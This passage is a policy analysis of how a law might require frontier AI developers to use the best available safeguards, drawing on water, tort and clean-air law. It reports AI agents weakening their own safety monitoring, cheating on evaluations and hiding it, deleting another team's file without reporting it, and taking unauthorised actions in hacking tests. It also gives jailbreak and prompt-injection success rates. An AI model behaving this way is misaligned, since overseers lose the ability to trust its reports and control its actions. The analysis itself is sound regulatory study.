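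Regulators might then turn to the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the probabilities would sensibly choose the second. But the rule works best when the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and many people expect very large gains from AI. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule generally a terrible idea for regulation, though attractive in some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

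Maximin would support something like the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence. It poorly describes the duty to use the best available safeguards, because that duty leaves the worst outcome possible and requires only protection that developers can afford. Sunstein's warning about losing large benefits therefore applies less to the duty than to a prohibition.

The first error, paying for safeguards that do too little, is fairly easy to fix. A drafter could let the agency leave a safeguard off the list if it would not be worth its cost even on the highest credible estimate of the risk. The agency could then drop the $200 million safeguard if even pessimists agreed that it averted only about $20 million in harm, but would have to keep it if they put the figure above $200 million. This power would be narrower than the one EPA received in 1996 to relax a limit. The second error needs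 a different remedy, such as a risk ceiling, because no change to the list can require safeguards that developers cannot afford.

### Leaving the choice to developers and certifiers

Some critics think the agency should not write a list at all. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that new technologies repeatedly provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation that outlasts the fear. Dickinson's examples run from the printing press, which the Catholic Church first welcomed as a "divine art", to comic books, video games and ChatGPT. In Dickinson's view, legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to regulate it in detail, and large companies are well placed to shape the rules to suit themselves. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky left the state, and its competitor Mastodon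 said it lacked the means to comply.

Procedure and litigation discourage agencies from updating a rule once they have made it. Dickinson would rely mainly on existing general laws on injury, fraud, contracts and crime, and would keep new legislation "rare, modest, and general".

The drinking water record partly supports the point about slow procedure. By January 2022, EPA had issued no new regulation through the selection process that Congress wrote in 1996, and an AI agency with a yearly deadline could well fall behind too. The historical false alarms about comic books and video games are weaker evidence, because neither was ever likely to kill thousands of people, and AI might. Judges develop general law by deciding cases after someone has suffered harm, and for an AI catastrophe the first case could come too late.

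The disclosure laws in California and New York partly reflect this view, because they let the developer choose its safeguards and require it to publish its plan. Anthropic's draft bill also reflects it in one respect, since under the bill the Commerce Department could never set safety standards.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, shares the doubts about a central regulator but also thinks lawsuits alone would not be enough during the transition to advanced AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies. Developers could choose to join one, and it would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and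 methods of checking, and the proposal includes measures meant to stop them from competing by lowering their standards.

Ball borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between systems built around a process and systems built around a goal, and wants AI governance to be built around a process. A zero goal fits the second kind of system. But a certifier still has to know what level of care it is certifying. One certifier could require the best available safeguards and another could accept whatever most developers do, and developers would have a reason to prefer the laxer one unless the government intervened.

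Ball would also apply the rules to companies instead of individual models. Thresholds based on a model's features become outdated quickly, and Ball notes that several failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, even though these were plainly at the frontier. The specimen clause would have this problem if it relied only on a computing threshold. Regulating the company would also cover models that it uses only internally.

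Unlike the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside assessment of the largest developers, Ball's scheme is voluntary. Developers have an incentive to join only to the extent that they fear being sued.

### Negligence as a duty imposed afterwards

In American law, someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care and so caused their injury. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

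This is a cost-benefit test that a court applies after the harm has occurred. A developer that omitted the $200 million safeguard from the earlier example would not be negligent, because the safeguard would have averted only $20 million in expected harm. Omitting the $15 billion safeguard would be negligent, even if the developer could not afford it.

Hand's decision in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is closer to the duty to use the best available safeguards. In March 1928, two tugs towing barges ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. The owners pointed out that tug companies did not generally supply receivers. Hand held them responsible anyway, because a suitable set was reliable and cheap, and because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard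 will not excuse their omission".

An AI developer could therefore lose a lawsuit even if its safeguards matched those of every competitor. The injured party would have to identify a better safeguard that was available at the time and worth its cost. EPA reasoned similarly in 1987 when it based limits on treatment that few utilities yet used. But EPA told the utilities in advance what they had to achieve. A tug owner, or an AI developer under this rule, has to work that out and later learns from a court whether it was right.

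Proving a claim is also difficult because the developer holds most of the evidence about what its model did and which safeguards it rejected, although disclosure laws would help. If a criminal used the model to build a weapon, the developer would argue that the criminal's choice, not its own carelessness, caused the deaths. Ball's protection would bar many of these misuse claims against developers that had joined.

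### Harms larger than the company

Liability encourages care only up to the amount a company can lose. Suppose a developer has $500 billion in assets and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. A safeguard costing $1 billion would halve that chance, averting $5 billion in expected harm, so a court applying Hand's formula would call the developer negligent for omitting it.

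The developer's own calculation is different because it can lose at most $500 billion if it omits the safeguard and the catastrophe happens. Its expected loss from lawsuits is therefore $500 million, half the price of the safeguard. A company that cared only about money would take the risk, even if the victims were certain to win in court. The gap between the total harm and the developer's possible loss widens as the catastrophe grows relative to the company.

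The same arithmetic limits Ball's scheme. If protection from lawsuits is worth at most $500 million to this developer, a certifier that demanded the $1 billion safeguard would give the developer a reason not to join. A legislature could require insurance, and insurers might insist on good safeguards before selling a policy. Insurance would raise the limit but not remove it, because no insurer could cover $10 trillion either.

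Money is also a poor remedy for death. In *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution*, the law professor Gregory Keating considers negligence law incomplete because it relies on damages to make people careful. Keating also thinks it doesn't make clear enough that severe and irreparable injuries call for greater precautions than injuries money can repair. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* contrasts tort law with the safety and feasibility standards in federal regulation, which require more precaution than is economically efficient.

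Liability should work better for smaller disasters. A developer with more than $5 billion in annual revenue could probably pay for many disasters near the $1 billion threshold in the US texts. Lawsuits over them would also make evidence about weak safeguards public.

A legislature can adopt both kinds of rule. The SAFE AI draft, for example, would combine government standards with liability for models' unintended actions. In many US states, breaking a safety rule meant to protect the injured person counts as negligence, or at least as evidence of it. A published list of available safeguards could therefore spare victims much of the work of proving that a better precaution existed. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a developer that followed the list might still be liable for ignoring a better safeguard that the agency had not yet added, unless the statute made compliance a defence.

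## Who decides which safeguards are feasible

Under a duty to use feasible safeguards, someone has to decide what proves that a safeguard works, which developers must be able to afford it, whose practice sets the standard, and who settles disagreements. For drinking water, EPA makes these decisions and the courts review them. EPA could draw on evidence from outside laboratories and from treatment plants that had already run the equipment. An AI regulator would depend much more for evidence on a few companies that would have to pay for whatever it required.

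### What proves that a safeguard works

Water law requires evidence from the field because equipment that works in a laboratory may do worse in a treatment plant. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is tested in the field when many strangers try to get round it, share what they learn and try again. A developer's own tests before release are closer to laboratory conditions, since its staff choose the attacks, when to stop and what to publish. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that most safety data on AI models still come from the developers.

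Public contests come closer to field conditions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public test results from an AI security company, includes a contest held from November 16 to 27, 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke through a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

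Even a filter that lets through only 0.3% of attempts may be too weak to guard against weapons. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 26% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). Real attackers raise that chance by learning from their failures, and developers can lower it by closing the attackers' accounts. A finding that a filter "works" therefore means little until the regulator specifies how many attempts it must survive. Faisal reports that Gray Swan's separate tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse found that they weaken under sustained pressure.

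Much less public information exists about safeguards inside a company. Outsiders rarely see how well a developer protects its model weights or supervises the AI agents it uses for its own work. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. Developers therefore need to test a monitoring system against the model it will supervise, and good results with last year's model may not hold for a new one.

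Models can also make test results unreliable by cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from the institute's hacking tests, with 475 runs for each model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, and most models would not admit it afterwards. A regulator would have to read the records of what a model did, because the score alone could be misleading.

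Taken literally, a field test can also keep new safeguards from becoming mandatory. The specimen clause counts a safeguard as available only if it works in deployed systems, so nobody has to use a new safeguard until someone has deployed it voluntarily.

EPA avoided this problem in 1987 by using laboratory data to project how a field-tested technology would perform on another chemical. Courts have accepted similar reasoning. In *BASF Wyandotte Corp. v. Costle*, a 1980 water pollution case, the chemical company Diamond Shamrock objected that no plant had the exact evaporation system on which EPA had based its requirements. EPA had adapted the system from a related industry, pesticide formulating. The court upheld the agency, reasoning that assuming the worst about every untried design would defeat Congress's wish to "push pollution control technology".

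An AI agency could use the same method. If a type of filter had worked for a year against requests about biological weapons, the agency could use independent tests to judge whether it would also work against requests about chemical weapons. For an entirely new kind of safeguard, the agency could order a short trial at one or two developers before requiring it of the rest. The statute would have to authorise such trials, because the specimen clause does not.

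### Which developer has to be able to afford it

A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would take 4% of a developer's revenue if that revenue is $5 billion, and 40% if it is $500 million, the level at which California's main duties begin. Whether the safeguard is affordable therefore depends on which developer the regulator considers. The specimen clause refers to frontier developers "as a class", and its meaning can be disputed when the class has only a few members of very different sizes.

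The cost of running a filter grows roughly in line with the developer's business, because it rises as more people use the model. But protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service costs much the same whether the developer has a million customers or a hundred million, and fixed costs like this could keep new companies out. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) compares audits and compulsory evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier.

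Water law judges whether a treatment is affordable by what large suppliers can pay, and then helps small ones comply. The U.S. Code requires EPA to list affordable technologies for three classes of smaller system, down to those that serve 25 people. These can include treatment units in individual buildings, but they must still meet the limit. When EPA reviews required treatment processes every six years, it also looks for cheaper methods that protect at least as well. An AI agency could copy both practices, for instance by approving a filtering service that several small developers share and pay for jointly.

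Looser standards are harder to justify for small AI developers than for small water systems. If a village's water has more arsenic than a city's, the extra risk falls on the village, whose residents also save the cost of treatment. But a small company's model could help someone attack people anywhere. The number of people at risk depends on what the model can do and who can get hold of it, so loosening standards for companies with low revenue could leave a very dangerous model with the weakest safeguards.

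#### Models with published weights

The choice of reference developer matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Most users of other frontier models send requests to servers that the developer or a partner controls. Filters can check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before the user sees it. Staff can look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, close an account, or replace a filter as soon as someone finds a way around it.

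All of these safeguards are separate from the model's weights, so someone who downloads the weights can run them on private machines without the filters. The developer cannot monitor requests to copies that other people hold or force updates on those copies. A cloud company that hosts the model could run its own filters, but a criminal would have good reason to run the model elsewhere.

Some safeguards remain in a model after its weights are released. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can remove hazardous material from the training data. Refusals are weak protection once the weights are public, because retraining a model to stop refusing costs a tiny fraction of what it cost to build. Knowledge left out of the training data is harder to add back, although a user with the right documents can supply some of it.

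If the agency's list included filters and monitoring, a developer that published its weights could not comply with the specimen clause, and would have trouble showing that any substitute was equally effective. The clause would then ban open-weight frontier models, even if the legislature had never voted on one. If the agency wrote a separate list of what is feasible for open-weight developers, that list would be short, so the duty would be weakest for the models that are hardest to control if they prove dangerous.

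Water law excuses some suppliers whose source water is too poor to treat to the limit. Open-weight developers have a weaker claim to an exception, because they choose to publish their models' weights. Still, publication lets outside researchers study a model closely, and it lets users keep their data private and avoid depending on one company. The most defensible rule would probably depend on capability. Developers could publish the weights of any model that would be acceptably safe without filters or monitoring, but would have to keep more dangerous models on controlled servers. A legislature should make that choice openly and not let it depend on how "feasible" is interpreted.

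### Whose practice sets the standard

An agency can work out what is achievable by studying engineering evidence or by looking at what the best companies already do. The Clean Air Act uses a precise version of the second method for toxic air pollutants, holding existing plants to the average of the best-performing 12%. According to the U.S. Code (2014), EPA counts only plants for which it has emissions data, and if a category has fewer than 30 plants, it averages the best five. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant.

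These minimum standards are called floors. A federal appeals court held in 2000, in a passage that a later opinion on FindLaw quotes, that they "apply without regard to either costs" or the Act's other factors. Once EPA has set the floor, it decides whether to go further, as a court decision on Justia explains, and at that point it does consider cost. (Any risk that remains is a matter for a later review.)

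In the first step, EPA bases the floor on what the best plants already achieve, so it doesn't have to decide whether the others can afford to match them. In a category of 50 plants, EPA averages the performance of the best 6, and the other 44 have to match that average.

The method stops working when an industry has few companies. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States. If each counted as one source, the "best five" would include all of them, and the floor would be the industry average.

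#### What the formula would do to real scores

Gray Swan's results on cheating by AI agents can illustrate the arithmetic. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and recorded how often each took an illegitimate shortcut, such as tampering with the program that scored its work. Faisal reports that one agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

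| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Two other OpenAI models | Between 0.8% and 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

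These rates are useful here only because they come from one test that an outside company gave to many developers' models. They do not measure catastrophic risk, since a model that rarely cheats at office chores may be able to do much more damage when it does than a weaker model that cheats often.

Suppose the industry consisted of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the developer of the best open-weight model, and the regulator judged each by its best score in the table. The scores are 0.8%, 4.1%, 8.0%, 50.9% and 16.6% respectively, and their average is about 16%. Google could double its cheating rate and still pass. Without xAI, the average would be about 7%, so including one poor performer more than doubles the rate the law would allow everyone.

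If the regulator counts each model as a source, instead of each company, the same formula and tests produce a standard roughly six to ten times stricter. The best five of the 20 models are four from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and their average is between 1.5% and 2.8%. Counting models creates a different problem, because the standard then mostly reflects the practice of one company, which could shift the average by releasing several similar models.

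With numbers this small, chance may also affect the order of the leading models. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order depends even more on the choice of test. On indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest, while attackers succeeded against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. No developer is best overall, so the regulator would have to choose a leader for each type of safeguard.

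The Clean Air Act's rule for new plants would suit AI better than the averages the Act uses for existing plants. Every new model would have to match the best safeguard already used on any similar model, however few developers there were. The rule ignores cost at that step, so a drafter would have to decide whether to keep the specimen clause's affordability test or let the richest developer's practice bind the others. The rule also wouldn't push the leading developer to improve, because that developer already meets it. To do that, the agency would need the power to require more than current practice, as EPA can, and to borrow safeguards from other industries. Banks and defence contractors, for instance, have long experience of protecting secrets from their own staff.

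When EPA calculates the 12% average, it leaves out plants that have only recently reached the strictest emission rate, generally within the previous 18 to 30 months. Copying this exclusion into an AI law would do real harm. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so the exclusion could remove nearly every safeguard worth adopting.

### Hiding a better safeguard

A standard based on the best current practice gives companies a reason to conceal what they can do. Suppose a developer invents a monitoring system that would halve successful attacks and cost $100 million a year to run. If the developer deploys the system publicly, the agency may list it at the next review. The no-backsliding rule would then stop the developer from dropping it, even if customers disliked it. If the developer keeps the system in research, it avoids the running cost, and nobody can show that the system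 works in deployment.

Wagner points out that strict rules can reward pioneers, but an inventor gains no such advantage if its rivals can adopt the safeguard just as cheaply. Safeguards are also easier to conceal in a small industry. Among hundreds of factories, at least one will probably install a better filter, and its results will be hard to hide. But five AI developers might all hold back without any agreement, because each expects the others to.

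A legislature could reduce the incentive by letting a developer try a new safeguard for a year without losing the right to withdraw it. It could also let inventors charge rivals a reasonable fee to use their safeguards. Under the Clean Air Act, required control measures already may not compromise patents or trade secrets. A list of AI safeguards could protect these too by stating what a safeguard must achieve without publishing its design. Publishing the design might also help attackers.

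The agency would still need to know which safeguards exist. The law could require developers to give it, in confidence, the results of all their internal safeguard tests, including tests of safeguards they decided not to use. Employees could report omissions. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, protected only whistleblowers who reported a violation of federal law. It would not have protected an engineer who revealed that a company had shelved a good safeguard, unless shelving or concealing it was illegal.

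### Who should write the list

The federal bills differ on whether developers, private verifiers, a government department or a court should judge safety. The table roughly compares five options for who could write a list of required safeguards.

| Author | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Highest: they have the models, the staff and the internal tests | Lowest: they pay for whatever they list | Days or weeks |
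| Industry body | High, if members share what they know | Low: members vote on their own costs | Months, because rivals must agree |
| Private verifiers | Good in places, but few firms exist | Depends on who hires and pays them | Weeks for one assessment |
| Government agency | Strong on weapons and intelligence, weaker on models | High towards developers, lower towards politicians | Usually a year or more for a rule |
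| Courts | Little technical knowledge | Highest | Years, and usually after a dispute or an injury |

Developers' record is a poor argument for letting them write binding rules alone. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that the companies have the deepest expertise, but it also reports that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a bare framework that describes its safety practices in general terms.

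An industry body would combine several companies' experience, which makes it a sensible source of test methods. But it would be poorly placed to judge how much its members should spend, because a standard that needs their consent is unlikely to be much stricter than the most reluctant important member will accept.

Private verifiers would be more independent if developers did not choose and pay them. Illinois's law requires audits, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by default to cause their clients the least trouble. The problem is worse than in ordinary financial auditing because there are so few developers. A verifier with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income by offending one of them. Gray Swan has a milder version of the problem. It pays for its public tests itself and runs them under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations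 to developers. An agency could make verifiers less dependent on developers by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the verifiers itself.

Khan notes that the annual audit in OpenAI's proposal would test whether a company had followed its own framework, so the company would still decide what the framework required. A government list of safeguards would give auditors a firmer standard.

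A government agency is the most plausible choice to write that list, mainly because it can compel evidence and has no product to sell. Khan notes that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but lacks access to the models, up-to-date methods and the developers' skilled staff. Because there are so few laboratories to cover, Khan thinks government assessment could be both faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. ARI similarly concludes that the government should do the checking at first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private market develops.

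The agency's main weakness is that it is slow, because binding federal rules normally require public notice, comments and a reasoned explanation. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later, according to Khan, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. Khan still defends this procedure, because an agency that could change its rules informally would be open to constant influence from the companies that understand the technology best.

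The water law partly addresses the problem of slow rulemaking by letting EPA issue an interim rule against an urgent threat. EPA then has three years to publish the cost analysis it skipped and five years to reissue or revise the rule. An AI agency could similarly add a safeguard to its list at once and take comments afterwards, with much shorter deadlines than EPA's. The AI statute should also say what happens if the agency is late. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release a model if the government had not finished evaluating it in time, so developers would benefit if the regulator were understaffed. It would be safer to keep the old list in force until the agency replaces it.

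An agency is also subject to politics. Bullock doubts that the Commerce Department would make AI safety a priority under Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has generally been sceptical of the subject. Bullock still thinks it is worth building the legal powers and the staff before a crisis. A duty to publish reasons would limit how far an unwilling official could quietly weaken the list.

### What "feasible" means in court

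Whoever writes the list, a developer that dislikes it will sue, and judges will have to decide what "feasible" means in the statute. The leading US case on the word is the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*. Textile companies had challenged OSHA's limits on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. The workplace safety law required OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible", and the companies argued that the agency also had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits.

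The Court disagreed. Justice William Brennan relied on dictionaries, which define "feasible" as capable of being done. In Brennan's reading, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable. OSHA therefore had to show that the industry could comply, but not that the benefits justified the cost. The agency had concluded that some marginal employers might close but that the industry as a whole would survive, and the Court accepted its evidence.

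Together with the previous year's Benzene decision, this ruling created a two-part test for workplace limits on toxic substances. OSHA first had to find a significant risk, and could then reduce it as far as the industry could manage. The survival of "the industry as a whole" is a workable standard for an industry with hundreds of mills. The standard is much less clear for frontier AI, where the closure of one company might remove a fifth of the industry.

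The dictionary meaning of "feasible" does not settle what it means in other laws. Congress told EPA to consider cost when deciding what is feasible for drinking water, and in 1987 EPA treated that as permission to reject a stricter benzene limit whose national cost seemed too high. McCubbin (2005), in *Risk in Technology-Based Standards*, thinks that even without a formal comparison, whether regulators call a technology "feasible" or "available" generally depends on whether its costs seem worth its benefits "in some vague sense". An AI statute that left "feasible" undefined could therefore impose either a strict duty or a loose cost-benefit test. The specimen clause is closer to the cotton dust case, since it mentions only what developers can afford. A drafter who wanted that result should add that the agency need not show that a safeguard's benefits exceed its costs.

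Precise drafting has mattered more since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended that practice, and judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

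In its 1987 benzene rule, EPA inferred from the removal of one word, "generally", that it could rely on technology few utilities used. If a utility challenged such a reading today, the court would owe the agency no deference. An AI agency would face many such questions. It might have to defend its view that a method used by one company is "available", or that companies that publish their models' weights belong to the same "class" as those that do not.

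*Loper Bright* left agencies more room on facts and on powers that Congress clearly gives them. Courts still review factual findings with some deference, so a finding that a filter survived a given test should be fairly secure. The Court also recognised that Congress may authorise an agency to define a term, or may use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency stays within its authority and explains its decisions properly. The statute should therefore state that the agency defines "available", "effective" and the classes of developer by rule. On enforcement, Bullock similarly advises Congress to spell out what happens when a developer's safeguards are inadequate, because courts have become sceptical of broad readings of agency power.

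Congress needs to grant an agency's largest powers in clear terms. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that EPA's authority to identify the "best system of emission reduction" did not allow it to make the electricity industry shift from coal to cleaner sources. A court might likewise rule against an AI agency that listed "do not release the model" or "do not publish the weights" as a safeguard without explicit authority.

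Drafters should also be careful about copying the water law's scientific standard, which requires EPA to use the best available peer-reviewed science and data from accepted or best available methods. Much of the useful evidence on AI safeguards is in company reports and test logs that no journal has reviewed, and developers could challenge a safeguard for that reason alone. Drafters would do better to copy EPA's duty to disclose important uncertainties and studies that contradict its estimates.

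Finally, the statute has to specify whether a safeguard remains compulsory while a developer challenges it in court. The Supreme Court ruled on the cotton dust limits three years after OSHA issued them. If a developer could suspend a requirement for that long by suing, the model it applied to would probably be obsolete before the court ruled. Keeping the requirement in force during an expedited appeal would make some developers pay for safeguards that a court later struck down, but that loss would usually be much easier to repair than the harm from a model released without them.

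## Whether growing capability defeats a technology benchmark

AI models become more capable while developers improve their safeguards, whereas benzene stays just as toxic while engineers improve the filters that remove it. The specimen clause is a technology benchmark, so it requires only what existing safeguards can achieve, whatever risk remains. It would therefore let the danger to the public grow while developers improve their safeguards.

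### How safeguards can improve while risk rises

Let H be the expected yearly harm from frontier models without safeguards, and f the share of that harm that the best available safeguards fail to prevent. Residual risk is then R = H × f. In the invented case below, H doubles every year and f halves every two years.

| Year | H | f | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 10% | $1.0 billion |
| 1 | $20 billion | 7.1% | $1.4 billion |
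| 2 | $40 billion | 5.0% | $2.0 billion |
| 3 | $80 billion | 3.5% | $2.8 billion |
| 4 | $160 billion | 2.5% | $4.0 billion |

After four years, R is four times higher, although every developer complied throughout. If H had stayed at $10 billion, the same safeguards would have cut R to $250 million.

R falls only if f shrinks by a larger factor than H grows. If H doubles every *a* years and f halves every *b* years, R changes by a factor of 2^(t/a − t/b) over t years, so it falls only when *b* is shorter than *a*. If H doubles every year, for example, developers would have to cut f by more than half every year for R to fall.

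The duty would still be useful. If developers had left f at 10%, R would have reached $16 billion in year 4, so the better safeguards prevent three-quarters of that harm. But supporters of a zero goal expect each review to bring the risk closer to zero, whereas here each review only slows the rise.

The no-backsliding rule doesn't solve the problem. Under the specimen clause, no revision may reduce "protection", which could refer to either f or R. If it refers to f, the agency complies by keeping the safeguards at least as strong, even if R quadruples. If it refers to R, the agency may be unable to publish any lawful list once models have improved faster than safeguards. A legislature that means R has in effect capped the risk at its level when the law took effect.

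Using a single H and f for all dangers also obscures the differences between them. Suppose misuse would cause $50 billion of harm a year without safeguards, and filters let through 1% of it. Suppose also that loss of control would cause $10 billion a year, and safeguards let through half. The residual risks are $0.5 billion and $5 billion, so halving what gets past the misuse filters would lower the total by less than 5%. Such uneven protection is a realistic worry, because Stelling and colleagues found that for loss of control, companies' frameworks typically describe open research directions instead of mitigations.

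### Why reviewers think the risk is still low

Nobody can measure H directly, but some of the most useful evidence about it comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

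They thought R was low mainly because H was low. A duty to use the best available safeguards affects f, and the review gives little reason to think that f was low too.

METR found much the same for AI that automates research, which could speed up AI development. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models, but only because later evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate the research. It considered Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. The company had, for example, counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risk from July's models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

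Anthropic's own ratings have moved in the same direction. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible" as of summer 2025. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company has since raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". The equation predicts an increase when H grows faster than f shrinks, but two verbal ratings cannot establish a trend, and the rating may have risen because Anthropic learned more about a risk that was already there.

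The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company redacted nothing. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent, pointing to social ties and a research centre that METR shares with some AI company staff. Such ties would be more likely to make METR too generous than too harsh, so they are a better reason to doubt that the risk was low than to doubt METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence.

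### How fast the danger is growing

METR also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a person. According to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), most forecasters expected the horizon at an 80% success rate to be three hours by the end of 2026. Models reached that horizon in April.

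The growth rate of METR's time horizon is better established than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to include uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This helps in judging whether R will fall, which depends on rates of change and not on the starting level.

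Time horizon is still a poor stand-in for H, because harm does not necessarily grow in proportion to capability. Suppose an attack has ten stages and must succeed at every one. A model that completes each stage 50% of the time succeeds in about 0.1% of attacks. At 80% per stage, it succeeds in about 11%, roughly 110 times as often. At 95% per stage, it succeeds in about 60%, which is less than six times as often as at 80%. H could therefore stay close to zero for years, jump within one or two generations of models, and then level off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

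Tests may not show how close a model is to such a jump. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on its abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) said that agents could already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. A model rebuilding a program has a clear target to check its work against, which it lacks in open-ended research.

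### How fast safeguards are improving

Nobody seems to have published results from testing the best safeguards in the same way over several years, so we can't say how quickly f is halving. The existing evidence is mixed.

Developers can respond quickly after a failure. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute reported incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, described changes the company had already made to its security and alignment work. But the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so improving those safeguards would not have prevented the incidents. A law that judged safeguards only by how well they work when switched on would not cover such cases.

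Gaps in a filter's coverage can matter more than its accuracy. Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It then raised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Suppose 5% of dangerous requests never reach a classifier, and it lets through 1% of the rest. The true f is then about 6%. Halving the classifier's error rate to 0.5% lowers f only to about 5.5%, while closing the gap lowers it to 1%.

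Outsiders find it harder to judge monitoring inside companies. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its risk report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Developers could make a large improvement by copying each other. A company that combined the strongest practices in the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. These scores measure written commitments, so they do not translate into values of f. But even if a new duty cut f to a third of its value by spreading best practice, a yearly doubling of H would cancel the gain in about 19 months. After that, R would keep rising unless someone invented better safeguards fast enough.

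### When capable models improve the safeguards

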